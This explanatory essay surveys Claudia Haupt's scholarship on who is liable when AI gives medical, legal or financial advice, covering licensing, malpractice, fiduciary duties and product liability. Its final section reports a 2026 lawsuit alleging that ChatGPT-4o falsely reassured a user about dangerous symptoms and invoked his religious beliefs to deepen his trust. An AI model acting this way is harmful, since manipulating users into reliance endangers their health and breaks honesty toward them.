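# Claudia Haupt on who is liable when AI gives medical, legal or financial advice

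## How the law makes human professionals answer for their advice

Claudia E. Haupt is a professor of law and political science at Northeastern University in Boston who writes on free speech, health law and the regulation of professional advice. According to her law school profile, *Claudia E. Haupt*, she practised information technology law in Cologne before her academic career and came to Northeastern in 2018 after research posts at Yale. She began to write about AI that year, and has since argued that the law should govern AI advice first through the rules that already bind doctors, lawyers and other advisers.

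This rests on an account of human advice that Haupt developed in three articles on US law: *Professional Speech* (2016), *Unprofessional Advice* (2017) and *Licensing Knowledge* (2019). She uses "professional advice" to mean advice that applies a profession's expert knowledge to one client's or patient's situation, within a professional relationship. A lawyer gives professional advice when telling a client whether to settle, but not when writing a newspaper column about settlements.

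### The knowledge gap

People go to professionals for knowledge they lack, so they are unable to judge the advice they get. A patient, for example, often can't tell whether the doctor has picked the right drug. Other trades have this problem too. Haupt quotes the legal scholar Kathleen Sullivan, who points out that a car mechanic can also lie about how bad a fault is. Haupt replies that the danger grows when the client's health, freedom or savings are at stake.

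Easy access to information does not close the gap between professionals and the people they advise. In *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), Haupt distinguishes information from knowledge. A site such as WebMD gives anyone access to the contents of medical books, but readers still need someone to interpret that information and apply it to their own bodies. Her point was about websites, and it applies less well to a chatbot that asks follow-up questions and answers about one person's symptoms. Haupt still uses the gap as her starting point, and the abstract of *Misplaced Trust in Artificial Professional Advice* (2026) opens with it.

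The client therefore needs advice that is accurate by the profession's current standards, complete enough to decide on, and suited to the client's case. The client still makes the decision. Haupt calls the places where the law can secure such advice "regulatory access points". They begin before an adviser is allowed to give advice and extend to lawsuits after the advice has gone wrong.

### From the licence to the lawsuit

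The first safeguard is licensing. A state forbids people to practise medicine or law until they have trained and passed examinations, so clients who cannot test an adviser's knowledge can rely on someone else having tested it. Critics have long said that professions favour licensing mainly because it keeps competitors out. Haupt acknowledges this tension but takes no position on how much self-interest is involved. A newer objection is based on the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. Critics argue that requiring a licence for a job that consists of talking means requiring permission to speak. In 2014 one federal appeals court struck down the licence for tour guides in Washington, D.C., and another upheld the one in New Orleans. For the professions, Haupt answers that licensing and free speech both protect the reliability of the expert knowledge that reaches the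 client. She concludes that the First Amendment permits licensing, but does not say that it requires it.

The authorities that grant a licence can also suspend or revoke it. This threat gives a doctor who wants to keep practising a reason to follow the profession's standards even if no patient sues. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019), Haupt doubts that a machine-learning system would change its behaviour in response to such a threat, and she considers instead whether the human professional is competent to use the system.

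The law imposes two fiduciary duties on a person whom another must rely on, and both are owed to the particular client. The duty of care requires competent and diligent work. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to act in the client's interest, so a competent lawyer who drags out a case for the fees still breaches it. Haupt draws on Mark Hall, a health-law scholar who explains these duties through trust. On his account, patients do in fact trust their doctors, and the law holds doctors to the expectations this trust creates. She also cites a sceptic, Robert Gatter, who thinks something closer to ordinary consumer confidence might be enough. She does not resolve the disagreement, but her case hardly depends on it, since on either view patients rely on advice they cannot check.

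Informed consent belongs mainly to medicine. A doctor must tell patients what they need to know to accept or refuse a treatment, and may be liable for failing to do so even if the treatment was sound. Haupt traces the idea to a 1914 New York judgment in which Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide what happens to their own body. The doctrine came to focus on information in the 1970s. American courts still differ on whether a doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know or what a reasonable physician would disclose. Under either test, the duty covers only what matters to the medical decision.

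Malpractice law provides a remedy after bad advice has caused harm. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with high blood pressure to replace an effective drug with a herbal tincture that does nothing, and the patient has a stroke some months later. To win damages, the patient has to prove five things.

1. Relationship. The doctor had taken this person on as a patient and so owed them a duty.
2. Standard of care. The court needs to know what a competent doctor would have advised, and normally learns it from other doctors who testify as experts.
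3. Breach. Swapping a working drug for a useless remedy falls below that standard.
4. Causation. The patient must show that proper treatment would probably have prevented the stroke. This can be the hard part, because some people who take their medication have strokes too.
5. Harm. Here it is the stroke and what follows from it. If the patient had gone back to the drug in time and come to no harm, there would be nothing to compensate, though a licensing board could still act against the doctor.

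### Professions as knowledge communities

The second step matters most to Haupt's theory, because someone has to decide what competent advice would have been, and judges and jurors mostly do not know medicine. Traditionally, the law has used the profession's own customs as the standard. A lawyer must show the competence and diligence "normally exercised by lawyers in similar circumstances", in the words of a restatement of the law that Haupt quotes, and a doctor can be held liable for departing from the norms of medicine.

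Haupt explains this deference by describing the professions as knowledge communities, which she defines as networks of people who share knowledge and experience through training and practice, work on similar problems, and have common notions of what counts as valid. Members use the community's knowledge and add to it, through journals and conferences as much as official associations. The individual adviser gives the client access to that knowledge. Since this access is what the client is paying for, it makes sense to judge the adviser against the community's knowledge.

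In 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that a fortune teller who worked as Psychic Sophie was engaged in professional speech because she gave personal advice based on each client's circumstances. Haupt objects that the court left out the knowledge community. This matters in practice because, without a body of shared knowledge, nobody could testify to what a competent fortune teller would have advised, and a malpractice claim could not get past the second step.

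Professionals disagree, so Haupt's theory needs a way to distinguish dissenters who still belong to the professional community from those who don't. According to Carl Coleman's 2017 Jotwell review of *Unprofessional Advice*, Haupt holds that doctors who reach an unusual conclusion by the profession's own methods remain inside the community. Her example is the doctors who recommended medical marijuana while the science was unsettled, and whom a federal appeals court protected against losing their licences to prescribe controlled drugs. A pharmacist who will not advise on certain contraceptives for religious reasons is outside the community, because the reason does not come from pharmacy. Malpractice law also allows for dissent, through rules that accept more than one school of thought, or a respectable minority, within a profession.

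A whole profession can be wrong. The American Medical Association campaigned in the nineteenth century to make abortion a crime, and psychiatry classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Haupt takes both episodes as evidence that professions revise their views through their own debates. They are also evidence of how long that can take, and a patient who received the standard advice in the meantime would have had little chance of winning a malpractice claim. Under her theory, courts should defer to professions only on matters of expert knowledge. Professions used to ban their members from advertising and call the ban ethics, and courts accepted this for decades. Haupt thinks the courts were wrong, because whether a dentist should advertise is an economic question on which dentists have no special expertise.

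### Advice to a patient and speech to the public

If the same doctor recommends the same tincture on television, the doctor will usually face no malpractice liability, even though a viewer who throws away their pills may be as badly off as the patient was. The doctor has not examined the viewer, does not know the viewer's circumstances and has taken on no duty towards them. Haupt adds a free-speech reason. She defines professional speech as communication by a professional, within a professional-client relationship, that conveys a knowledge community's insights for the purpose of giving professional advice. A doctor on television has no such relationship with viewers, and so has the same freedom as any other citizen to say things that are wrong.

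Haupt cites court decisions about books to show how the law treats advice given to the public. A Pennsylvania court held in 1989 that a publisher was not liable for the death of someone who had followed a diet book, and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled the same way on a mushroom encyclopedia whose use had led to liver damage. Both decisions protected publishers, so they support the point about doctors only indirectly. A closer example is a dentist who publicly questioned the safety of amalgam fillings, against the consensus of the profession. Following the constitutional scholar Robert Post, Haupt treats the dentist's statement as private opinion, which the state may not censor even if the profession thinks it mistaken. A doctor who sells the tincture is in a weaker position, because the law protects advertising less than opinion.

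Free-speech law ordinarily leaves listeners to sort good ideas from bad, and it treats rules that punish speech for its content, as malpractice law does, as suspect. Many lawyers explain malpractice law by saying that advice is just part of a regulated activity and so falls outside free speech. Haupt thinks this concedes too much. Patients consult a doctor because they cannot sort good medical advice from bad themselves, so the law has to secure the quality of the advice in another way, and it uses the profession's knowledge as the standard. A doctor who fails to convey that knowledge can be liable, and a doctor who conveys it accurately is constitutionally protected from a legislature that wants patients to hear something else.

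This is a theory about what the law should recognise, and the US Supreme Court has not adopted it. In a 2018 case the Court said its precedents did not recognise professional speech as a separate category, though it treated malpractice liability as long established. Haupt's CV lists a citation of *Professional Speech* in Chiles v. Salazar, the Court's 2026 decision on conversion therapy, but that citation is in the dissent.

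### Haupt's starting point for AI

Haupt's two 2019 articles on AI apply this account to AI as a new participant in the relationship. *Artificial Professional Advice* deals with medicine, and *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* with the professions generally. In both, she argues that the law should regulate the human relationship that AI enters, and should look first to the rules that already govern it. She presents this as a first step. In her view, existing rules respond to most uses of AI in professional advice but not all, and lawmakers should change them where they fail. In the medical article, she also openly assumes that AI does not entirely replace human doctors, at least for now, so "the professional" is still a person.

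The emphasis on people comes from Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale. Balkin retells the legend of the Golem of Prague, a clay creature that a rabbi makes to protect the Jewish community. In this version nothing goes wrong, because the man in charge of the Golem is righteous. Balkin uses the story to argue that problems with algorithms usually come from the people who design and deploy them, decide what to use them for, and choose the data. People also deal with each other through algorithms, which often hide the relationship between them, and this last point matters most to Haupt. A clinic that uses software to advise patients still has duties to those patients.

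Haupt sees no need for Balkin's "information fiduciary" analogy when the service is itself professional. Balkin applies the term to companies that hold people's data, and the duties of care and loyalty he describes are usually narrower than a doctor's. Haupt thinks a therapy app, for instance, should carry all the duties of a therapist because it provides therapy.

Two rival proposals start from the technology. One would have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate medical AI as a medical device. Haupt notes that medical devices have become hard to define because so much health software runs on consumer electronics. She also cites Nicholson Price, a law professor who observes that opaque medical algorithms can count as a way of practising medicine, which state law governs and the FDA typically does not. Her main objection is that assessing each form of AI separately focuses on the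 technology, when the law should first settle what patients should be able to expect from those who advise them. Device law also offers no protection to the clients of lawyers or accountants.

The other proposal is a new federal agency for AI as a whole, which Andrew Tutt has called "an FDA for algorithms". Haupt agrees that a high-level regulator makes sense if the aim is to cover all of AI, and notes that such proposals tend to focus on how companies develop it. But she thinks the rules for AI advisers are best set at the state level, because the states already license human advisers and supply the malpractice law. Supporters of an agency say that the federal government has more expertise. Haupt answers that they have mostly meant expertise in technology, while judging medical or legal advice takes knowledge of medicine or law.

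Haupt acknowledges that relying on state law risks creating fifty different regimes, and points to how the professions have handled this so far. Courts gradually stopped measuring doctors against local colleagues and adopted a national standard, and many states share a bar examination while each still licenses its own lawyers. These precedents work for people, who usually practise in one or two states, but a developer can release one model in every state at once, and the history of the bar examination does not show how fifty licensing boards would agree about it. Haupt claims only that it is not clear AI poses challenges beyond the reach of state law.

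## When a doctor or lawyer relies on AI

In two 2019 articles, Haupt leaves responsibility with the human professional because, in most of the uses she discusses, a person still decides what to tell the client. In a typical clinical decision-support program, as Haupt describes it, a doctor enters the patient's data, and the program compares them with a threshold from published guidelines and recommends treatment if the patient has crossed it. Because the doctor can read the guidelines and reject the recommendation, the advice the patient receives is the doctor's.

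Doctors themselves insisted on this role. Haupt retells an anecdote about Watson, an IBM system that its admirers expected to become the best doctor in the world. Early users told IBM that they were licensed to practise medicine and would not let a computer tell them what to do. IBM then reprogrammed Watson to show how likely its suggestion was to be useful and to let doctors look for themselves.

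This analysis depends on Haupt's assumption that AI does not replace doctors "for now". Although she cites findings that image-reading systems already outperformed individual clinicians, she assumed that a doctor would stand between the system and the patient. That still holds where AI advises a clinician, but there are now exceptions. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) mentions a pilot in Utah in which a platform called Doctronic renews prescriptions for certain non-controlled drugs. If the AI authorises the renewal, there may be no doctor's decision for a court to judge.

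### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks an AI system how much of a blood thinner to give a patient with weak kidneys. The answer is twice the safe dose, the doctor passes it on, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. Haupt does not analyze a case like this, so the results below are inferred from the customary standard of care.

If the doctor simply copied the AI's answer, the patient has a good claim. Other doctors could testify that they check such a dose against the drug's label or with a pharmacist. Blaming the computer would not help, because the doctor chose to adopt its answer.

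Suppose instead the doctor did check. The pharmacist saw nothing wrong because the dose is normal for most patients, and the doctor took every precaution colleagues usually take. Judged by custom, the doctor would likely not be liable, and the patient would get nothing from the doctor even though the advice was wrong.

The outcome is harder to predict if the doctor could not have known that the AI's advice was wrong. For example, the system may have calculated a dose from hundreds of measurements in a way nobody can retrace, and reference books may have no figure to compare it with. If doctors in the field routinely follow this system, custom protects the doctor. An early adopter lacks that protection because relying on the system departs from custom. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt cites Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein, who object to custom-based liability in general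 because it "taxes innovators".

The system might also have been right. Suppose it recommended half the usual dose, but the doctor ignored it and prescribed the usual dose, and the patient bled. The doctor would probably not be liable, because he did what other doctors do, even though the system's recommendation was better. That would change once following the system became customary.

### Why a human check may fail

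A human check protects the patient only if the doctor can judge the AI's answer, and a medical licence does not guarantee that. Haupt makes this point with the example of a licensed physician who must supervise an AI system but knows nothing about technology. She wants licensing rules to take account of technical literacy but does not say how much doctors need. She also thinks clinicians may not be the people who need the deepest understanding.

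Even qualified professionals can stop paying attention when they supervise decision-support software, because people who work with it are prone to automation bias, a tendency to trust the output too readily. Haupt cites the writer Nicholas Carr's example of software that helps radiologists detect cancer. It tended to make less discerning readers of scans more reliable in fairly easy cases, but it could make experts worse at difficult ones, and experts who relied on it were more likely to overlook certain cancers. Haupt quotes the advice that clinicians should treat a prediction like a laboratory result, which may be wrong or may not apply to the patient in front of them. This advice mostly restates the problem, because automation bias is a failure to treat predictions that way.

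Machine learning makes the check even harder because the doctor may be unable to find out how the system reached its answer. Haupt writes that the main gap in knowledge will then be between the AI and the client, rather than between the professional and the client. A doctor who passes on an answer without being able to assess it is in much the same position as the patient. Haupt raises, but does not answer, Nicholson Price's question of whether knowing that a system is generally reliable should be enough to protect a doctor who follows it. The doctor's position between the developer and the patient may also shield the developer from some claims, but Etkin and Joralemon note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can act as an intermediary when the system's reasoning is opaque.

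Medicine was opaque long before AI. Doctors use treatments that nobody can fully explain, and a researcher working on Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital that assesses the risk of sepsis, remarked that the human body is a black box too. Haupt observes that custom shields doctors from liability for such treatments if a professional standard has developed around them, and she offers this as a partial answer to the problem of opaque AI.

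A standard of care based on custom is only as good as the custom. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, recalls that oncologists were once so sure of radical mastectomy that they prevented clinical trials for decades, and thousands of women underwent a worthless operation. A custom-based standard would have protected the surgeons throughout, and it would also protect doctors if they customarily used an unreliable AI system.

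Haupt also raises the possibility of a special consent rule for some technologies but does not propose one. She quotes Price, who doubts that a reasonable patient would find a system's opacity relevant to the decision, because doctors do not have to disclose how strong the trial evidence is for most treatments they recommend.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

Haupt asks what happens to the standard of care once AI diagnoses better than human doctors, but does not answer the question. She points to The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 decision about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By this reasoning, a court could find a doctor negligent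 for failing to use a superior AI system even if most doctors did not use one.

Haupt cites the decision as evidence that courts have demanded progress even where custom sets the standard, but it is weaker evidence than she suggests. Peters cites it for the rule in ordinary negligence cases, where custom is relevant but does not bind the court. Doctors were the exception to this rule for most of the twentieth century.

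A. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worry that tort law could make doctors rely too heavily on AI. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), which Haupt cites, they argue that malpractice law will require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably superior. Hospitals would then come under pressure to leave diagnosis entirely to machines. Later systems would learn mainly from machine diagnoses that doctors could not easily audit, and the quality of care could fall. They would change the standard of care to keep physicians meaningfully involved. Haupt's 2019 articles assume a human decision-maker, and this change would make one a legal requirement, though automation bias makes it uncertain how much the human would contribute.

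Custom has been losing influence as the standard for malpractice. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose restatements courts often cite, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. It defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) describes this as a shift from what physicians do to what they should do. Haupt's 2019 account of custom as the malpractice standard was already too simple, since by Peters's count about forty percent of states used the language of reasonable care by 2000. But no reported court opinion had examined the restatement by March 2025, and American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), which reproduces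 the abstract of a JAMA article, warns that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

In the invented case, the new test matters most to the doctor who ignored a correct answer. If competent doctors regarded the system's dose as correct, the patient might win even though most doctors still prescribed the usual amount. An early adopter with good scientific reasons would also be safer from liability than under a test based on custom.

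According to Haupt's CV, the approved draft cites *Artificial Professional Advice* in a comment on the standard of care, though this does not mean that the Institute shares her views. The new test arguably suits her theory better than custom did, because it measures doctors against what their peers know to be competent care, and a profession's customs can lag well behind its knowledge.

Courts have decided too few medical AI cases to show how jurors would apply either standard, so researchers have run experiments. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a case where a chemotherapy dose harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. Her doctor had chosen the dose after consulting the hospital's AI system. Each participant read one of four versions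 of the case and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings were as follows.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and keeping to standard care raised it by about 0.3. A doctor who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong therefore loses some sympathy, even after following standard care. Participants still leaned towards the doctor in every case, with all four averages above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. They found it about equally reasonable to accept standard and nonstandard advice from the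 AI.

The experiment used one scenario, and its participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. Still, American participants judged accepting and rejecting unusual AI advice about equally reasonable, which counts against the fear that malpractice law will deter doctors from following such advice.

### Updating the professional's duties

The threat of losing a licence is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves, so Haupt considers disciplining its programmers instead. She finds this less useful the more the system's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and concludes that disciplining AI "may be beside the point". Since discipline is meant to keep advice competent, she argues that regulators should ensure professionals are competent to use AI, and that any new duties should fall on those professionals.

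Haupt uses law as her example. A comment in the American Bar Association's model rules tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and several states have adopted measures to make sure they do. Haupt reports criticism that these rules are too vague. Katherine Medianik, writing in 2018, found no standards for what makes a lawyer competent in relation to AI.

The model rules also require lawyers to exercise independent professional judgment. Haupt thinks this will probably be incompatible with letting AI do part of the advising. Medianik makes the narrower point that a lawyer who relies on AI adopts its results, and that blind reliance may violate the rule. Her version seems easier to apply. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI system how long a client has to sue has exercised judgment if he then reads the statute, but not if he passes on the date without checking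 it. Haupt says that the rules need updating, but she does not draft the new duty or specify how much checking a lawyer owes the client.

### What doctors have heard since 2023

In 2023, Haupt and Mason Marks, who has degrees in medicine and law, published the article "AI-Generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond" in JAMA. It surveys the medical uses of generative pretrained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Haupts' “AI-generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond” Published in JAMA*, it also considers whether new regulation is necessary to reduce safety and legal risks to patients and clinicians.

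The same year, Mello and Guha, in *ChatGPT and Physicians' Malpractice Risk*, advised doctors to use chatbots only as a supplement to more traditional guidance, because the answers were not yet accurate enough. That judgment was about the models of early 2023. Their legal comparison of AI advice to clinical practice guidelines has held up better. Courts had already let doctors cite a reputable guideline in their defence, and some had let patients use a doctor's departure from one as evidence of negligence. In either case, experts testified about whether the guideline was reliable and suited the patient. A court could ask the same two questions about an AI recommendation.

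Under the new restatement, doctors can cite their compliance with a guideline in their defence, but a doctor's departure from a guideline cannot prove a breach. If courts extended this rule to AI, a doctor could ignore the system without being found in breach for doing so. Courts may not extend it, because it covers guidelines from authoritative bodies, and a chatbot's answer does not come from one.

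By 2025, lawyers were discussing when doctors might have to use AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke still calls it safest to use AI to confirm a doctor's own judgment, but expects that jurors may come to see following AI advice as reasonable even when it departs from the traditional standard of care. Brian Anderson, who heads the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI, says in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that patients will be able to sue over a failure to use AI once professional groups write its use into their guidelines. This is close to Haupt's view that the knowledge community sets the standard.

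Etkin and Joralemon look at AI advice that the doctor never requested. They argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask whether patients have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. Hospital accreditation rules already require clinicians to find out which drugs and supplements a patient takes, but they do not fully cover drugs the patient has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice or is thinking of starting. Etkin and Joralemon propose a short question at intake, an independent assessment of whatever the patient reports, and a written record of the doctor's reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

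They argue for asking partly because patients do not volunteer the information. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% had never had a patient disclose using AI, while 30% believed that most of their patients used it. The legal part of their argument is a prediction that depends on courts coming to see chatbot advice as something a careful doctor would expect. Practical guidance already encourages doctors to discuss AI with patients. *When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room*, from the malpractice insurer COPIC, tells doctors to record that they discussed AI-generated information and why they accepted or declined it. The health lawyer Meghan O'Connor, in MedCity News' *What Happens When Patients Trust AI Over Their Doctor?* (2026), calls silence the riskiest response. Asking at intake can help only patients who see a doctor before they act on the chatbot's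 advice.

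## When a chatbot advises people directly

A person who follows a chatbot's advice without seeing a doctor or lawyer has no professional to sue. In *Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt said that machine learning poses the greatest challenge to the existing rules when it advises patients directly. Most other technologies fit those rules fairly well. In telemedicine, for example, a doctor still advises the patient, but by video. A chatbot replaces the professional to whom the rules apply, so there is no licence for a board to revoke, and a malpractice claim fails at its first step because no doctor has taken the user on as a patient.

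In a 2018 blog post, *the algorithm will see you now*, Haupt asked who is liable for harm from bad AI-generated advice and how fiduciary duties apply to it. Her 2019 articles discuss unsupervised systems in only a few paragraphs.

### "Dr. A.I." and its disclaimer

Haupt's example is "Dr. A.I.", a symptom checker that HealthTap connected to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, in 2017. HealthTap's press release introduced it as an "always-on physician". Amazon's site carried a disclaimer that Dr. A.I. "is not a doctor" and offered information, not medical advice, and that anyone with an emergency should contact a doctor. Haupt cites both texts without remarking on the contradiction. The contradiction matters for liability because a company that advertises a physician encourages people to rely on the product, even if it disclaims responsibility when they do.

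Haupt expected people to consult Alexa about their health and warned that a wrong answer could delay treatment. A website can list several possible causes of a symptom, but a spoken reply is short, and a listener may take the first answer as the correct one. Unlike WebMD, Alexa also converses with its users, and Haupt left open whether this affects how far people rely on the advice.

Her point about the single spoken answer is dated because chatbots now write long replies that cover several possibilities. The effect of conversation now matters more. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's briefing, describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full clinical details, but people who used chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, no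 better than with a Google search. Users left out symptoms, and the chatbots failed to ask about them. The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. It also measured people's decisions, which are not quite the same as their trust in the chatbot.

Haupt does not say whether a disclaimer would defeat a claim, but she cites an older argument about online medical advice, that a doctor-patient relationship can be implied when someone asks a physician for advice and the physician agrees to give it. A developer can argue that its disclaimer is a refusal to agree, though the user can answer that the chatbot diagnosed the problem anyway. In MedCity News, the health lawyer Meghan O'Connor doubts that such disclaimers will always hold up and expects courts to take years to divide liability among developers, patients and providers.

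### Licensing the system in advance

Haupt treats licensing the AI itself as a secondary question while a licensed professional supervises it. Once advice reaches the client unsupervised, she writes in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, "the system itself ought to be subject to advance licensing". Incompetent advice can do serious harm whether it comes from a person or a machine. She draws on the law professor Ryan Calo, who suggests considering some form of certification where AI performs a task that requires certified skill in a human. Calo observes that society has sometimes done without certification once a technology has proved itself under supervision. Haupt thinks this may be acceptable only for a time.

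Haupt does not say what test a system would have to pass. The choice matters, because the chatbots that did so poorly with real users in the Oxford study would probably have passed an examination modelled on medical boards, with complete written cases. A licensing authority would have to watch lay people use the system. It could also set limits on particular errors, such as underestimating the urgency of an emergency. ArentFox Schiff reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, did this in 51.6% of emergencies in a Mount Sinai evaluation.

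Haupt also does not say whether the developer or the deployer would need the licence. The developer knows how the model works and can change it, but the deployer decides whether to offer it as a general assistant or as a therapist. A doctor can practise for decades after passing the boards, while a developer may replace its model several times a year. Haupt does not say in her articles whether each version would need a new licence.

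Other scholars would regulate the people who build the systems. Sharma (2025) discusses Bryan Choi's idea of treating software engineers as professionals for malpractice liability, and argues that real professionalisation would also need self-governing institutions. This would settle who is responsible on the developer's side. But it fits awkwardly with Haupt's theory because engineers' shared knowledge is about software, so they could testify that a colleague had tested a model badly but not that its advice on a blood thinner was wrong.

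Licensing could also leave some people with no advice at all. Haupt points out that technology adds value where skilled humans are rare, and gives the example of a surgical robot. The same point applies to people who cannot afford a lawyer. They might be worse off if a state kept a mediocre legal chatbot off the market. Haupt does not say how good a system must be when the alternative is no advice.

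### The same duties as a human adviser

In Haupt's view, a therapy app owes its users the duties of a therapist as well as those of Balkin's "information fiduciary", which cover only personal data. Suppose a user has recovered and no longer needs the app, but the company earns money for every month the user stays. A therapist's duty of loyalty would require the company to let the user leave, whereas a duty limited to personal data would only require it to handle the user's records properly.

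Software has no money to pay damages, so the duty has to bind a person or a company. Haupt's example is Talkspace, an app that connects users with human therapists. She quotes a journalist who asked whether an app that controls the records and much of how clinicians talk to patients is a platform or a clinic. If it is a clinic, the duties fall on the deployer. She also quotes Frank Pasquale, a law professor who would hold the manufacturer of a diagnostic device to the standards of the physician the device replaces, which suggests that the duties fall on the developer. Haupt does not choose between the deployer and the developer.

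According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer currently has no inherent fiduciary relationship with the people who use its system. It owes duties to its shareholders, and perhaps to the companies that deploy the system. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a related objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019, when they doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its directors owed loyalty to stockholders and its profits came from exploiting users' data. The objection is weaker against Haupt, because law firms and clinics also want to make money, and the duty of loyalty exists partly to restrain them. But a lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practise, and a developer faces no equivalent penalty.

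Haupt returned to this debate in *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), which her CV lists as an eight-page essay on information fiduciaries and the value of analogy. Her newest work on AI advice, *Misplaced Trust in Artificial Professional Advice*, is due to appear in a symposium issue of the Boston University Journal of Science and Technology Law. She presented it at Yale in March 2026, at a conference on the global political economy of AI. Its abstract begins by describing the professional relationship as a distinctive social interaction. In 2019 Haupt said only that fiduciary duties may shift if people stop placing their trust in the human professional, while the title of the new paper describes trust in artificial advice as misplaced.

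Giving AI "the same" duties as a human is difficult in finance, because human financial advisers do not all have the same duties. In the United States an investment adviser is a fiduciary, but a stockbroker or insurance agent who recommends a product generally owes the customer less. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has proposed with Tom Baker and Kyle Logue that robo-advisers, which give automated financial advice, should meet the highest standard that applies to humans. They would also require a licence for robo-advisers that use generative AI to match customers with financial products. Taken literally, Haupt's principle would give a robo-adviser that sells annuities the duties of an insurance agent, while their proposal would give it those of a fiduciary. A good argument for the stricter rule is that one biased system can steer far more customers into bad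 products than one biased agent. The rule would fall mainly on the deployer, the firm that offers the advice.

### Product liability, from tool to actor

Haupt's third suggestion starts from law professor David Vladeck's progression, in which AI begins as a tool, becomes an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and may end as an actor in its own right. While AI is a tool, the doctor who uses it is the obvious person to hold liable. Haupt notes that tort law treats surgical robots as agents. For more autonomous AI, she asks whether product liability might be appropriate.

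Under product liability law, a maker or seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product. Deciding when a design is defective is hard, and American law has two main tests for it. Suppose a man tells a voice assistant that his chest hurts after dinner. It replies that he probably has heartburn and does not mention his heart. He goes to bed and has a heart attack.

Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from a 1965 restatement of the law, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The man would argue that anyone expects a medical assistant to mention a heart attack. The developer would reply that it told him in a disclaimer not to expect a diagnosis. The man's case would be stronger if the advertising promised a physician. Jurors might find it hard to say what ordinary people expect from a technology that changes every few months.

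Under the risk-utility test, from a 1998 restatement, the man has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product unsafe. He might propose a chatbot that asks about sweating and arm pain and tells users when to call an ambulance. The developer could object that this would send thousands of people with heartburn to hospital. The disclaimer helps the developer less under this test, because a warning does not normally excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

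Haupt writes that both tests "initially" seem able to cover the change from tool to autonomous system, but she does not work out a liability regime. She also does not say how liability would be split if a developer supplied the model and a deployer altered its instructions, though product liability would usually apply to the developer as the maker.

Malpractice liability depends on what a competent professional would have advised, but neither of these tests does. In a malpractice case, other doctors could testify that no competent doctor would have ignored the man's heart. In a product case, the developer could admit the answer was bad and still win if the design was reasonable overall and no better one was available. Product liability therefore gives the patient someone to sue but may offer less protection than malpractice law would.

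Courts have also had to decide whether AI advice is a product. The federal court that ruled on the mushroom encyclopedia in 1991 refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. More recently, the court in Garcia v. Character Technologies let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed, as the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard notes. That case concerned the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, not professional advice. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, so the ruling did not lead to a verdict.

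DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 California statute, AB 316, that bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Haupt's terms, developers and deployers cannot avoid liability in California simply because the AI has become an actor. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

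### Four disputes from 2026

These disputes all arose after Haupt's 2019 articles, and the applications of her approach to them are inferences, not positions she has taken.

In July 2026 a Florida pastor named Winters sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. It repeatedly assured him that his dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious, and it drew on his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust. In July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. His doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the advice. Winters also alleges that the safety disclaimers faded as the conversations went on, and that OpenAI had already acknowledged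 a risk of emotional overreliance in its documentation.

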